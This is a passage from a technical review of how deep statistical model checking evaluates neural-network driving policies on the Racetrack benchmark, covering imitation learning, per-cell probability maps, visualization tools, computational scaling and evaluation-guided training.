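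This supports the view that an expert should plan for the uncertainty that the policy imitating it will face. However, a bad assignment in the clinic does limited harm and the day continues, whereas one bad acceleration can end a race. The study therefore provides little evidence about the near-the-wall argument. Its small gains from DAgger also do not generalize to Racetrack, where DAgger raised the success rate for random starting cells on a dry road from 57% to 92%.

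Even if the expert takes chance into account, imitation may fail because the expert drives too well for the learner to copy. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) describes an expert that takes a short, narrow road between two cliffs instead of a longer, safer road to the same place. If no network of the available size can stay on the narrow road, a learner that copies the expert will fall. The Racetrack study made the same argument about driving near the wall six years later. Ross and Bagnell's example also shows that the short road may be the right choice for the expert even when the learner should not follow.

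Ross and Bagnell also criticize DAgger for treating all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. Their alternative, AggreVaTe, tries out an action, lets the expert finish the run and trains the network on the resulting cost. The network learns to avoid moves from which even the expert can't recover. But because the cost is measured with the expert driving the rest of the run, the network can also choose the narrow road. On Racetrack, one remedy might be an expert that plans for more noise than there is, because the networks that imitate it would then have a wider margin for error.

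### High agreement can hide total failure

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) gives an extreme example of the difference between good single decisions and a good policy. Dennis Gross is not the Gros of the Racetrack papers. In his experiments, a large language model writes the weights of a small network directly, and Storm computes how likely the resulting policy is to meet a requirement. In one task, a taxi has to complete two jobs and must never carry a passenger with less than four units of fuel.

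One of the networks met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. The language model then edited the weights to match a data set of optimal actions. Agreement rose to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. After a round of feedback from the model checker, the probability returned to 1. On a similar task without the fuel rule, two networks with about 39% agreement achieved the best possible probability because their mistakes were in states that did not affect the result.

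These networks did not learn by ordinary training, so they provide no evidence of how often imitation fails. They do confirm that a network's share of optimal actions can give no indication of its test result, even when the labels are correct and chosen to optimize exactly the probability that the test measures. The passive network's 98.85% share of optimal actions on Racetrack is therefore weak evidence that it drives safely.

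### Combining the two methods, and larger tasks

Gros and colleagues recommended research into combining expert data with reinforcement learning. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) describes one such combination for a 717-state model of intensive care. A network first learns to copy the policy that Storm computed as best for survival, then trains further by reinforcement learning while a filter replaces unsafe actions. On Racetrack, copying an expert first could eliminate Q-learning's long search for its first success, and reinforcement learning could then correct mistakes that the network makes when it drives on its own.

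A model checker can provide an exact expert only when the state space is small enough. *1-2-3-Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (2024) avoids this limit by learning decision trees from optimal policies for small versions of a model and applying them to larger ones. This works when the same rule is optimal at every size. It can fail for safety over a fixed period, because a policy that minimizes the risk of a crash for K steps may not leave the car in a good position for later steps.

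Gros and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to more complex control of autonomous vehicles. Real steering and braking are continuous, which could make imitation harder than it is with Racetrack's nine accelerations. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), errors build up less when states and actions are discrete. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that small errors can grow exponentially in continuous tasks, even if the system is stable when left alone. The proof depends on the learner not knowing how the system responds to its actions. A developer with a formal model does know this and could in principle use the model to avoid the problem, but doing so may take too much computation in practice.

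## Probability maps by starting cell and the flaws they exposed

Instead of reporting one success rate for random starting cells across the whole track, Gros and colleagues calculated a rate for each starting cell and coloured the cell to show it. These maps showed that several networks with good training curves failed when started from large areas of the track.

### Making a map

A probability map requires one DSMC analysis for every cell that is not a wall. The analyst sets the model's initial state to that cell with velocity (0, 0), modes simulates runs until the estimate meets the error bound, and the map colours the cell by the result. The network, the noise level and the property stay the same across the map. Gros and colleagues mapped the probabilities of crashing and of reaching the goal, and they suggest mapping other properties, such as the probability of reaching the goal within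 a set number of steps. Unless stated otherwise, the networks below were trained from random starting cells and drove with 20% noise.

Baier and colleagues colour goal probability in eight uneven bands, with boundaries at 0.998, 0.99, 0.97, 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The bands are much finer for good cells than for bad ones, so 0.26 and 0.49 look the same. Because the boundaries at 0.99 and 0.998 are only 0.008 apart and the error bound is 0.01, a cell can land in the wrong top band by chance. Among hundreds of estimates, a few will also have errors larger than this bound. Neither problem affects the findings below, which concern whole regions and large differences.

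### Crash risk of the best networks

For the first maps, Gros and colleagues took the network with the highest return on each of the three tracks and estimated its crash probability from each starting cell. The probability was below 0.1 in most cells on Barto-small, but above 0.5 over significant parts of Barto-big and Ring. An engineer who chose networks by their return would still have kept these.

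Gros and colleagues report that choosing accelerations uniformly at random gives a probability below 0.1 of reaching the goal from anywhere except right at the goal line. The networks did far better, so they had clearly learned to drive, but on two of the three tracks they could not reliably reach the goal from far away.

Crash probability generally rose with distance from the goal, which would happen even if the driver had no particular weak spot. With a constant 3% chance of crashing at each step, the crash probability would be 26% for a ten-step drive and 60% for a thirty-step drive. Exceptions to the trend are more informative. On Barto-small, the risk was relatively high in the left turn just before the goal, although cars starting there had only a short way to go. Since these cars started at rest, their own acceleration must have led to the crashes.

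### A stress test on a slippery road

The crash maps don't show how much of the risk a better policy could have avoided without simply parking the car. For the second case, Gros and colleagues used goal probability instead, which a car can't raise by standing still. They took a Barto-big network trained at 20% noise and mapped its goal probability at 20% and 50% noise. For comparison, they used mcsta to compute the highest goal probability that any policy could achieve at 50%.

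The network's values matched the optimum only near the goal line and fell well short of it elsewhere. The optimal driver did not always reach the goal either, so part of the loss was unavoidable. For each cell, the chance of failure splits into two parts:

1 − G = (1 − G\*) + (G\* − G),

where G is the network's goal probability and G\* the optimum. If a cell had G = 0.4 and G\* = 0.9, to take invented numbers, the noise would account for 0.1 of the failures and the driver for the other 0.5.

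Raising the noise from 20% to 50% makes driving much more dangerous. If a driver has room for three attempts to brake before a wall, the chance that all three fail and the car crashes is 0.2³ = 0.8% at 20% noise and 0.5³ = 12.5% at 50%. A fourth attempt lowers these chances to 0.16% and 6.25%. A careful driver can therefore recover a lot of safety by braking earlier, if the track has room.

The network could not adjust to the higher noise because its 15 inputs do not include the noise level. In any given state it picked the same acceleration at 50% noise as at 20%, while mcsta computed the optimal policy for 50%. The difference G\* − G therefore includes both mistakes the network would make at any noise level and losses from having trained at 20%. Computing the optimal policy for 20% noise and evaluating it unchanged at 50% could separate the two. If that policy did about as badly as the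 network, the network's losses would come mainly from the change in noise rather than from poor learning. The published comparison includes neither this baseline nor the optimum at 20%.

Gros and colleagues let analysts decide whether to reject the network and ask for retraining, or relax a test that even perfect driving can't fully pass. Either decision requires knowing the optimum, which mcsta can compute only if the state space is small enough. *The Modest State of Learning, Sampling, and Verifying Strategies* (2022) extended the Racetrack experiments to a broader comparison of deep learning, policy sampling and probabilistic model checking.

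### Twenty thousand more episodes

In deep Q-learning, engineers usually have only the return to help them decide when to stop training. On Barto-big, the average return rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 episodes and reached its maximum at 90,000. Gros and colleagues mapped the goal probability of the networks saved at these two points. The probability rose overall, as the return had, but it fell below 0.25 in an area near the start of the track.

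An average could hide this. Suppose the area contains 5% of the starting cells, each 40 steps from the goal, and success there falls from 90% to 20%. If every failed run crashes at step 10 for a reward of −50, the expected return from those cells falls from about 56 to −23. The average over the whole track falls by only 4 points, and an improvement of a little over 4 points in the other cells would cancel that loss. The curve the engineers rely on is also noisy. If it averages 500 episodes, about 25 of them start in the bad area.

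Discounting worsens the problem in this part of the track, because reaching the goal from a distant cell adds less to the return than reaching it from a nearby one. Yet under the original rules, every race begins at the start line.

The two maps come from a single training run, so they don't establish that long training tends to damage a network. Goal probability fluctuates between saved copies, and a copy from slightly earlier or later might have had a different area of low goal probability, or none. But the copy with the highest return had such an area, and the training curve didn't show it. Engineers can use the map to direct further training at that area. According to *PyDSMC*, current methods for evaluating neural agents still often rely on training curves alone.

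### The route that training never found

The largest flaw appeared on the Ring track, where Gros and colleagues compared a network trained only from the start line with one trained from random starting cells. The network trained from the start line had made no use of the upper part of the track.

The researchers traced this to the car first reaching the goal by the lower route. Positive value then spread backwards along that route, making the car more likely to take it from the start line, and each further success reinforced this tendency. The upper route might be just as good, but the car rarely took it, so the value estimates for that route never improved. With a different random seed, the car might have first reached the goal by the upper route.

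In the training curves that Gros and colleagues plot for Ring, the car that always began at the start line first reached the goal after about 17,000 episodes, while the car with random starts first reached it shortly after training began.

The learning curve does not reveal the ignored half, though for a different reason than on Barto-big. On Barto-big, the bad area counted toward the average, but other cells outweighed it. Here the ignored half did not count at all, because every training episode began at the start line and took the lower route, so a network that could drive both routes would have had no better curve. Comparing the two networks' curves would not reveal the flaw either. Episodes with random starts are shorter on average, so discounting reduces their rewards less, and their returns are higher even if the driving is no better.

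Whether the ignored half is a defect depends on how the policy will be used. The problem will go unnoticed if the car always starts at the start line and the lower route is open, but Gros and colleagues call it highly detrimental when a policy has to be robust across most of its environment. Their project page, *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, lists checking for a preference between equivalent routes as one use of the method.

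Random starts also don't always give the better network. In his master's thesis, Gros trained networks with and without random starts on Barto-small with 10% noise, and tested each network both ways. The table gives the results for one network of each kind.

| Trained from | Tested from | Goal | Crash | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start line | Start line | 99.14% | 0.39% | 0.47% |
| Random cells | Start line | 89.23% | 10.77% | 0% |
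| Start line | Random cells | 95.73% | 0.35% | 3.92% |
| Random cells | Random cells | 97.79% | 2.21% | 0% |

On the original task, the network trained from the start line was clearly better. Even from random cells it crashed less often than the other network, and it reached the goal less often only because some of its cars never finished. The choice between a crash map and a goal map would therefore have changed which network looked better.

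With only one network of each kind, an unlucky seed could explain much of this. But the results fit a plausible trade-off, in which training from the start line concentrates practice where the race begins and training from random cells spreads it out. On small tracks the car finds the goal either way, so concentrated practice can help. Random starts are necessary on Barto-big, where start-line training never reached the goal. Gros's record of the visited cells shows the car repeatedly covering the area around the start line, with visits falling off sharply towards the goal. Gros suggests starting from random cells until the car reaches the goal repeatedly, then switching to the original task, but leaves this for future work.

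### Where the cars crash, and whose fault it is

A flat map colours the cell where a run began. If cars from twenty cells all hit the wall at the same bend, those twenty cells turn red and the bend may look harmless. The map also doesn't show the car's route or its speed on arrival.

The Saarland group and computer graphics researchers at TU Dresden built a three-dimensional viewer, *TraceVis*. They used the Modest Toolset to generate a full set of runs for each starting position and velocity. The viewer shows every track cell as a box whose colour and height can both represent the crash probability. The user picks starting positions and velocities with a selector on the track. For a chosen start, the height of each box on the walls and borders gives the probability that the car crashes at that spot.

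TraceVis also draws individual runs as tubes along the track. Noise makes runs from the same start diverge, so drawing them all would produce a tangle. To avoid this, the tool can group runs by the cell where they end, with successes in blue and crashes in orange to red. Another view merges the runs and draws each move as an arc, which is higher the more often cars make that move. A space-time plot uses height for time instead, which separates a fast route from a slow one over the same cells. On a track like Ring, such views would show a preferred route even where both routes are safe and the flat map is a uniform colour.

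Baier and colleagues add that the tool helps to identify crashes caused mainly by a bad decision of the network, as opposed to noise. This is harder than it sounds, because the decisive mistake may lie several steps before the crash. On maps small enough for mcsta, an analyst could settle the question with numbers. Let V(s) be the best achievable goal probability from state s, and suppose the driver chooses action a in s and the car lands in s′. The change in V then has two parts:

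V(s) − V(s′) = [V(s) − E] + [E − V(s′)], with E = Σ T(s, a)(u) · V(u),

where the sum runs over all states u that the action could have led to. The first bracket is the cost of the decision, which is zero for an optimal action and never negative. The second is luck, good or bad. Added up over a run that ends in a crash, the two parts together come to V(s₀), all the probability there was to lose.

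The late driver in the corridor was at x = 1, moving at speed 1 towards a wall at x = 3, with 20% noise. If a stopped car can always get to the goal, the best achievable probability of reaching it from there was 0.96. Coasting to x = 2 was a mistake that reduced this by 0.16, to 0.8. The driver then braked correctly, but the brakes failed, so the remaining 0.8 was lost to bad luck. Someone who looked only at this last step would wrongly attribute the whole loss to noise.

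### Looking at the network's preferences

*Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack* (Groß, Klauck and colleagues, 2022) presents a later tool that displays what the network computes, whereas TraceVis displays what happens when it drives. (David Groß works in Dresden and is not the Timo Gros of the Saarland papers.) The tool draws a glyph, or small symbol, for each state. The simplest glyph is a coloured drop that points in the direction of the chosen acceleration. A second one averages the nine directions, weighted by the network's estimated returns. The most detailed, the Q-Glyph, displays all nine estimates, using a ring in the middle for keeping the velocity and eight spikes around it that point outwards for positive values and inwards for negative ones.

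The user can start a simulated run from any glyph, but the glyphs need only one network evaluation per state, so the overview appears very quickly. On a track called Maze, the tool evaluated ten networks on 606 cells with 121 velocities each, about 733,000 evaluations, in 3.2 seconds. A cell can hold glyphs for many velocities, and the user can stack glyphs from several networks to compare them.

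The researchers used such stacks to compare a network at the end of training on Maze with a copy saved after 70% of the episodes. In several places near the bottom of the track, the earlier copy set off towards the goal and the later one stood still. The Q-Glyphs there had hardly changed, so a tiny shift in the estimates had been enough to make the network choose the wrong action. On River, a track with several goal lines, the car trained with one random seed had reached the upper-left goal first, and the finished network drove there even from places where other goals were closer. A network with another seed generally went to the nearest goal but did not move from some cells. A flat map would show the stationary cars as a low goal probability, but it would not show the detours if the cars arrived safely.

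Unlike the flat maps, the glyphs depend on the network's own estimates, which can be badly wrong. With rewards between −100 and 100, no true return can lie outside that range, yet some networks predicted values below −1,500. The tool cuts these off at −100 by default. Estimates this far off may still rank the actions correctly, but they are of little use for predicting what will happen to the car.

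Groß and colleagues also read the estimates as a measure of how certain a network is, but this reading calls for some caution. Forty steps from the goal on a dry road, with a discount factor of 0.99, the best action has a value of 67.6 and one that takes an extra step has a value of 66.9. Even a perfect network would produce nearly equal spikes there, because the choice matters little for the return and not because the network is unsure. Finding out whether the car arrives requires simulation.

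In a study with 20 people who knew the field, participants answered 84% of the questions about single networks correctly, such as where a policy was undecided. They had the most trouble reading stacks, and 55% preferred the simplest glyph. No comparison group used ordinary heat maps, so the study can't show how much the glyphs added.

### What a car at rest can't tell

A probability map shows one state per cell, the one with velocity (0, 0). If each velocity component can range from −5 to 5, each cell has 121 possible states.

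The maps omit nothing for a race that begins at rest, because the estimate already weights each fast state by how often the network reaches it. They are less informative when the car may start out moving, for instance if a human driver hands over control halfway round. A cell can be almost perfectly safe from a standing start but hopeless if the car starts at speed 4 towards the nearest wall. TraceVis and the glyph display address this by letting the user choose the velocity, but the user then has up to 121 maps to look through.

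Gros and colleagues describe the map more generally as dividing the state space into sets and testing one representative from each. Here, each set corresponds to one cell, and its representative is the car at rest in that cell. They think this kind of overview makes sense in many applications, but say that how to divide the states, or how to help users do so, is an open question. They suggest that dividing them by physical location might work in many cases.

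A good division would put states with similar goal probabilities together, so that any member could speak for the rest. Racetrack cells don't meet this standard. One alternative is to average over velocities,

G(c) = Σ μ(v | c) · G(c, v),

where G(c, v) is the goal probability from cell c at velocity v, and μ(v | c) is how often the network passes through c at that velocity. This would describe the cell as the network actually uses it, though it would leave blank every cell that the network avoids, such as the upper half of Ring. Taking the worst velocity instead would turn almost every cell red, because some velocities doom any driver. The worst shortfall from the optimum would be more useful, but it requires mcsta. Each choice answers a different question, and the standing start has the advantage that everybody understands it.

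### Tasks that don't fit on a map

Some models have no physical locations to map, such as firewire_dl, in which devices on a data connection elect a leader. An analyst can still estimate the probability of success from that model's initial state. Groß and colleagues expect position and velocity to remain useful for organizing the analysis of moving machines, even those with a complicated internal state. They acknowledge that the internal state would need its own display and that systems with several agents would need further techniques.

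In *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (2025), the same researchers, Gros, Groß and colleagues, added other cars to Racetrack, along with ice, sand and broken road. In this version, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of cars, so a cell no longer has a typical state to test. The researchers write that it is "very unclear" how to extend the earlier displays to this setting.

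Their new tool marks where cars get into danger, rather than colouring each cell by what happens to cars that start there. It searches a set of recorded runs for critical states, in which a car will crash within D steps unless some car changes velocity. At each position, four rings show the number of critical states with D = 0, 1, 2 and 3, where 0 is an actual crash. The tool works with any number of cars because it only counts these states. But the counts are not probabilities. A junction may have a high count simply because most runs pass through it, and a dangerous corner that no recorded run visited has a count of zero.

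The researchers tested the tool on 68 students, half of whom got a plain display of the runs without the rings or other aids. When asked to classify given situations, the students with the full tool did better on most questions, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When asked to find examples of each kind of situation themselves, they gave about 15% more correct answers, a difference significant at the 99% level. They explained 90% of those correct answers correctly.

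## How the effort grows with policy quality and map size

Probability maps take a lot of computing, since every cell needs hundreds or thousands of runs. In their 2022 journal paper, Gros and colleagues measured how this effort changes as a network trains and as the track gets larger. The time for one cell is roughly

runs × decisions per run × time per decision.

The number of runs depends on the goal probability, because outcomes vary most when success and failure are equally likely. The number of decisions depends on the track and the driver, and the time per decision depends on the simulator and the network.

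### A network against a hand-coded driver

Gros and colleagues saw two ways a neural network could make the analysis too slow. Its behaviour might vary so much that the estimates need too many runs, or calling it at every step might take too long. To check the first possibility, they compared their networks with a simple driver they wrote by hand and built into the JANI model.

According to Klauck, this driver heads for the nearest goal cell and accelerates only if the car could still stop before the next wall. It brakes if the current speed would lead to a crash. When a wall blocks the direct path to the goal, the car stops in front of the wall and then moves along it until the path is clear.

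The hand-coded driver needed more runs than the networks because it took more risks. It stayed closer to the walls than the networks, which had learned to keep their distance. Its probability of reaching the goal was only moderately lower than theirs in large areas, but clearly lower near the start of Ring and in the first half of Barto-big. According to Klauck, the driver's test for a safe speed ignores the possibility that braking fails, so on a slippery road some of its runs crash and others succeed.

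A more careful hand-coded driver with the same goal probabilities as the networks would have needed as many runs. The comparison therefore doesn't show that networks take less effort to analyse than ordinary programs, and Gros and colleagues warn against overinterpreting it.

Building the network took at most 6 milliseconds, and each call to it took between 1 and 4 milliseconds. Gros and colleagues call this overhead negligible, but they do not report how long the analysis of the hand-coded driver took. A difficult cell with 18,000 runs of 15 decisions each needs 270,000 calls, which would take between 4.5 and 18 minutes on a single processor. A network with fewer than 6,000 weights should need far less than a millisecond per call, so a faster implementation could probably save much of this time.

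### Half-trained networks take the longest

Gros and colleagues saved networks for Barto-big after every 5,000 training episodes, up to 25,000. For a finer version of the track, where training took longer, they continued up to 45,000. The average analysis time per cell first rose with training and then fell, which they call an easy-hard-easy pattern. Poorly trained networks crash almost at once and well-trained ones nearly always reach the goal, so both give consistent results. Networks in between crash on some runs and succeed on others, so the estimate needs many more runs.

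An invented example shows how large the effect can be in a single cell. The run counts follow from modes' adaptive stopping rule at the usual precision.

| Driver | Goal probability | Decisions per run | Runs | Decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1% | 4 | 1,209 | 4,836 |
| Half-trained | 50% | 10 | 18,441 | 184,410 |
| Strong | 99% | 15 | 1,209 | 18,135 |

The weak driver is cheaper than the strong one, although both need the same number of runs, because its runs end sooner.

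The measured differences were smaller, with averages of roughly 5 to 35 seconds per cell. A half-trained network is more reliable from some cells than from others. If it always succeeds from half of the cells and always crashes from the other half, its average goal probability is 50%, but each cell needs only the minimum of about 490 runs.

Gros and colleagues showed such local differences by comparing a good and a bad network cell by cell, on a version of Barto-big with nine times as many cells. According to Klauck, both networks had trained for the same number of episodes but with different settings. Near the start line the bad network usually crashed, so it took much less time to analyse than the good one. In the first bend its results became unpredictable, and some cells took more than ten times as long to analyse as for the good network. The gap in analysis time narrowed towards the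 goal but widened again in the last bend, where the bad network often failed. Some cells there took longer for the bad network, even though it hardly ever succeeded from them, because the good network's runs were so short and reliable.

This pattern depends on weak networks failing by crashing. A network that makes the car park or drive in circles needs relatively few runs, but each run can use all 10,000 steps allowed. At 1 millisecond per decision, 490 such runs would take about 80 minutes on one processor, unless modes detects that the car has stopped.

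The pattern also depends on the fixed error bound of 0.01, which is too coarse for small crash probabilities. Under the normal approximation, estimating the crash probability to within 10% of its value takes about 3,500 runs if the probability is 10%, 38,000 if it is 1% and 384,000 if it is 0.1%. With this relative bound, the effort keeps growing as the network improves.

### The same track on finer grids

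To study the effect of map size, Gros and colleagues replaced every cell of Barto-big with an N × N square of smaller cells. The track keeps its shape, but the grid grows from 30 by 33 cells to 60 by 66 at N = 2 and 150 by 165 at N = 5. Klauck adds that they lowered the noise to 10% for these experiments to make the very large maps easier to drive.

The car's speed still changes by at most 1 in each step, so its acceleration is smaller relative to the track. On a straight road, a car that starts and finishes at rest needs 10 steps to cover 25 cells, speeding up to 5 cells per step and then braking. It needs 20 steps to cover 100 cells. Driving this way takes twice as many decisions over four times the distance, while driving at a fixed speed takes about four times as many. In either case, the collision automaton has four times as many cells to check.

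The group trained five networks for each size from N = 1 to N = 5, chose them to have similar returns, and analysed each from every cell of its map. The main results were:

- The models had millions of states at the smaller sizes and almost 150 million at N = 5. These numbers far exceed the possible combinations of position and velocity, probably because the model also has separate states for the steps of the collision check.
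- The number of runs per cell hardly increased with the size of the map. In Klauck's plots it lies between about 1,000 and 5,000 for well-trained networks, and the differences between networks are larger than any trend.
- The average time per cell grew linearly with map size, up to about 140 seconds for the most demanding network.
- The total time for a whole map grew much faster and reached about 500 hours.

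The total grows faster because a larger map has more cells to analyse and each cell takes longer. At N = 5 there are 25 times as many cells as at N = 1. The paper does not specify whether "linear" refers to N or to the number of cells. If it refers to N, the effort for a whole map grows with N³ and is 125 times as large at N = 5. If it refers to the number of cells, the effort grows with N⁴ and is 625 times as large.

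Gros and colleagues also analysed less well-trained networks. Those with 20% of the best return took much less effort to check, as expected. Networks with a middling return were not clearly harder than good ones, which seems to contradict the easy-hard-easy pattern. (Klauck's text defines "middling" as 50% of the best return, but a caption gives 70%.) The group concludes that the hard phase is short and only loosely related to the return. This makes sense, since the return is an average over the whole map, while the number of runs depends on the goal probability in each cell.

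The whole study took 158,377 processing hours, or about 18 years on a single processor. Gros and colleagues used five virtual machines with eight virtual processors each. If the figure counts every processor separately, all 40 would have been busy for about 165 days. The scripts are public, in *Artifact for the Scalability Study of the STTT Paper* (2022), but few groups have enough computing time to repeat the whole study. Gros and colleagues did repeat some analyses several times with the same network and found only negligible differences, mostly due to the machines.

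### How far the claim of scalability goes

Gros and colleagues conclude that DSMC can scale to non-trivial applications. The evidence is good for a single starting state, although part of it follows from the statistics alone. However many states the model has, 18,445 runs are always enough for their error bound and confidence level. The number of runs can grow with the map only if the networks get worse, and only up to this limit. The nearly flat run counts therefore mainly show that the group trained similarly reliable networks for all five map sizes.

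Matching the networks by average return did not make them equally good everywhere. In a cell-by-cell comparison of N = 2 with N = 5, the largest differences in time came from areas where one network drove badly. With only five networks per size, this variation could hide a moderate effect of map size on the number of runs.

All the maps are also versions of one track, so a larger N makes the journey longer but adds no new kind of difficulty. A maze of the same size could require much longer runs. A second car would vastly increase the number of states without necessarily making the runs longer, so DSMC should gain a greater advantage over exhaustive methods from a second car than from a finer grid, provided that a network can learn the task.

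For complete maps of small tracks, an exhaustive method may well need less computation than DSMC, but the study does not compare the two. On the original Barto-big, one network call for each of the almost 120,000 combinations of position and velocity would give the complete policy, and value iteration could then compute the goal probabilities of all cells together. DSMC analyses each cell separately, so with 500 cells, 1,000 runs per cell and 15 decisions per run, it needs 7.5 million calls, many of them for states that the network has already evaluated. Storing the network's outputs would avoid these repeated calls but use up some of the memory that simulation saves.

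Including cars that start in motion takes more computation. The group collected data for TraceVis, the three-dimensional viewer, from 25 starting velocities per cell and estimated the probability of ending in each wall or goal cell separately. Klauck reports that this took 17 hours for Barto-small and 20 hours for Barto-big on 25 virtual machines, even though the group recorded individual runs on Barto-big for only seven of the velocities.

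The analysis is easy to divide among many machines because the runs are independent of one another, and so are the cells. This shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computing time.

### Larger networks and image input

The scalability study did not vary network size, which Gros and colleagues name as an important question for later work. A larger network makes each decision slower, but checking it takes no more runs than checking a smaller one with the same goal probability.

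In an extreme example, *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) applied SMC to a simulation in which agents on a grid move house if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. In one version, a large language model was used to classify which neighbours were similar to a single agent, while the other agents followed a simple rule. This version and the one without a language model both needed only 20 runs to reach the chosen precision, and their results were statistically indistinguishable. But the analysis took about 2 seconds without the language model and 8,917 seconds with it, or about 7.3 seconds per call to the model.

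A Racetrack driver that slow would make DSMC impractical on the same hardware. If the calls ran one after another, a single cell with 1,000 runs of 15 decisions would take about 30 hours, and a difficult cell with 18,441 runs would take more than three weeks.

Networks that read images can be much faster. *PyDSMC* reports that analysing an agent took about 2 minutes on an extended version of Racetrack and 10 hours 38 minutes on the Atari game Breakout. Most of the difference comes from episode length, which averaged 32 steps in Racetrack and 26,484 in Breakout. The Racetrack analysis used about 23,000 episodes and the Breakout analysis 10,000, so both took very roughly 0.15 milliseconds per step. The tool can simulate several copies of a task at once and pass their observations to the network together, and the test machine had a powerful graphics card.

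For DSMC on a formal model, image input would require drawing a picture of the model's state at every decision. If drawing the picture and evaluating the network together took 20 milliseconds per decision instead of 1, the strong driver in the table above would need about six minutes per cell instead of 18 seconds. The half-trained driver would need about an hour.

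## Using the estimates to steer further training

An engineer who finds a weak area on a probability map, such as the one near the start of Barto-big, can start more training episodes there. Gros and colleagues automated this in their 2021 paper *DSMC Evaluation Stages*. Training pauses at each evaluation stage while DSMC scores each region of the track, so that later training can concentrate on the weak regions. An extended version appeared in *ACM Transactions on Modeling and Computer Simulation* in 2023.

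Early versions of both methods it describes appear in a master's thesis from the same group, *Deep Statistical Model Refinement* (Meerkamp, 2020). Meerkamp also drew two of the maps that the group later used to test the methods.

### Two ways to favour weak regions

Training begins with 10,000 ordinary episodes. In the first evaluation stage, DSMC gives each region J a score E(J) between 0 and 1, based on one representative state. On Racetrack, each region is one cell, and its representative state is the car at rest in that cell, as on the maps. The score can be the goal probability, or the return rescaled so that the worst value is 0 and the best is 1. Training continues for another 10,000 episodes with priorities based on these scores, and then the next stage updates them. With ten evaluation stages, training takes 110,000 episodes in total.

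Evaluation-based initial distribution (EID) changes where episodes start. The probability of starting in region Jᵢ becomes

p(Jᵢ) = (1 − E(Jᵢ) + εₚ) · β(Jᵢ) / Σⱼ (1 − E(Jⱼ) + εₚ) · β(Jⱼ),

where β(Jᵢ) is the probability of starting there in the original task, and εₚ is a minimum priority, set to 0.2. Suppose there are three equally likely regions with scores of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3. Their weights are 0.25, 0.3 and 0.9, which add up to 1.45, so episodes start in them with probabilities of about 0.17, 0.21 and 0.62.

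Without the minimum priority, these probabilities would be about 0.06, 0.12 and 0.82, and the network would train little in the regions where it already performed well. The 2021 version had no minimum. The researchers added one because they found it made training more stable and kept the network from forgetting parts of the task.

Evaluation-based prioritized replay (EPR) leaves the starting cells alone and changes which stored experiences the network learns from. Each experience in the replay buffer carries a label for the region Jᵢ in which its episode began, and its priority is

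δ = (1 − E(Jᵢ) + εₚ)^α.

The program picks each experience with probability proportional to δ^α, where the exponent α controls how strongly the scores count. The experiments used α = 1, so in the example the program is 3.6 times as likely to pick a given experience from an episode that began in the weakest region as one from an episode that began in the strongest. Ordinary prioritized replay uses the same mechanism but favours experiences for which the network's estimate was furthest from its target.

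The label records where the episode began because a car that starts in a weak region may make its fatal mistake several cells later. Meerkamp also tried basing the priority on the cell where the experience took place. This often favoured experiences of little use for learning, perhaps because a cell's score describes a car at rest and many experiences there involve fast cars.

EPR takes effect faster than EID because new scores immediately change the priority of every experience in the buffer, while under EID they affect only later episodes. The buffer can hold 100 million experiences, and 110,000 episodes of at most 100 steps produce no more than 11 million, so the program never discards any. After the last stage, only 10,000 of the 110,000 episodes remain for EID to influence.

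### The reward stays the same

Scoring regions by goal probability lets training take the real aim into account without using it as a reward. But the network still learns to maximize the discounted return, and the action with the highest expected return in a given state does not depend on where episodes start. If a network had learned the exact values everywhere, neither EID nor EPR could make it choose a slow, safe route over a fast, risky one with a higher expected return. They can help only where the network has learned badly. Bad learning probably explains many of the failures on the probability maps, since a network that fails in most runs from a cell usually also gets a return far below the best possible.

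Meerkamp tried training on the undiscounted goal reward instead. On Barto-small with 50% noise, the network learned to drive reasonably well, then lost the ability within a few thousand episodes, much as some of Gros's networks did without a discount. The car drove back and forth between the same few cells. Meerkamp tried forbidding the car to return to a state, to repeat an action in the same state, or to revisit a cell except while braking to a stop. None of these rules prevented the collapse. Evaluation stages could not have repaired such a network either, because the goal probability was close to zero everywhere, so they would have given every region the same weight.

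### Maps with dead ends

There was little room for improvement on the older Racetrack maps. On Barto-small with 50% noise, Meerkamp's ordinary networks reached the goal in 92.67% of runs on average, and those trained with an early form of EID reached it in 92.83%. The optimum was 95.41%. Most cells were about equally difficult, and every run from the left part of the map had to pass through the same area, so training covered that area well wherever episodes began.

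Meerkamp therefore designed maps with more varied difficulties. River has several goal lines, branching routes and a dead end. Maze has a single goal line at the end of long, narrow paths with many dead ends. A car in a dead end has to move away from the goal before it can get closer. The 2023 experiments used 50% noise on Barto-big and River, but 10% on Maze because its narrow paths are already hard enough.

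The researchers also used MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, in a version with six obstacles that move at random. The agent can turn left, turn right or move one cell forward, and it loses if it runs into a wall or an obstacle. It has no velocity, so it never needs to brake. A region is the set of all states with the agent in a given cell, whichever way it faces and wherever the obstacles are. The researchers trained these networks for 40,000 episodes with three evaluation stages.

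As baselines, *DSMC Evaluation Stages* uses four algorithms:

- ordinary deep Q-learning (DQN);
- DQN with ordinary prioritized replay;
- dueling DQN, which estimates separately how good a state is and how much better or worse each action is;
- an advantage actor–critic, which trains one network to choose actions and another to judge the results.

The researchers added EID and EPR to DQN and dueling DQN. The actor–critic has no replay buffer, so they could combine it only with EID.

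### Gains in the difficult regions

With the return as the score, EID and EPR mostly reduced the variance in return across a map's cells, by up to about 40% compared with the DQN baselines. The effect was clearest on Maze, where the gains were largest in the dead ends and in the corners on the right, far from the goal. The average return also rose slightly, so the variance did not fall only because the networks drove worse in the easy cells.

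Records of the visited cells on the River map show that ordinary DQN spread its training fairly evenly, while EID and EPR concentrated on the critical parts. This supports the explanation that the networks improved because they trained more in difficult places.

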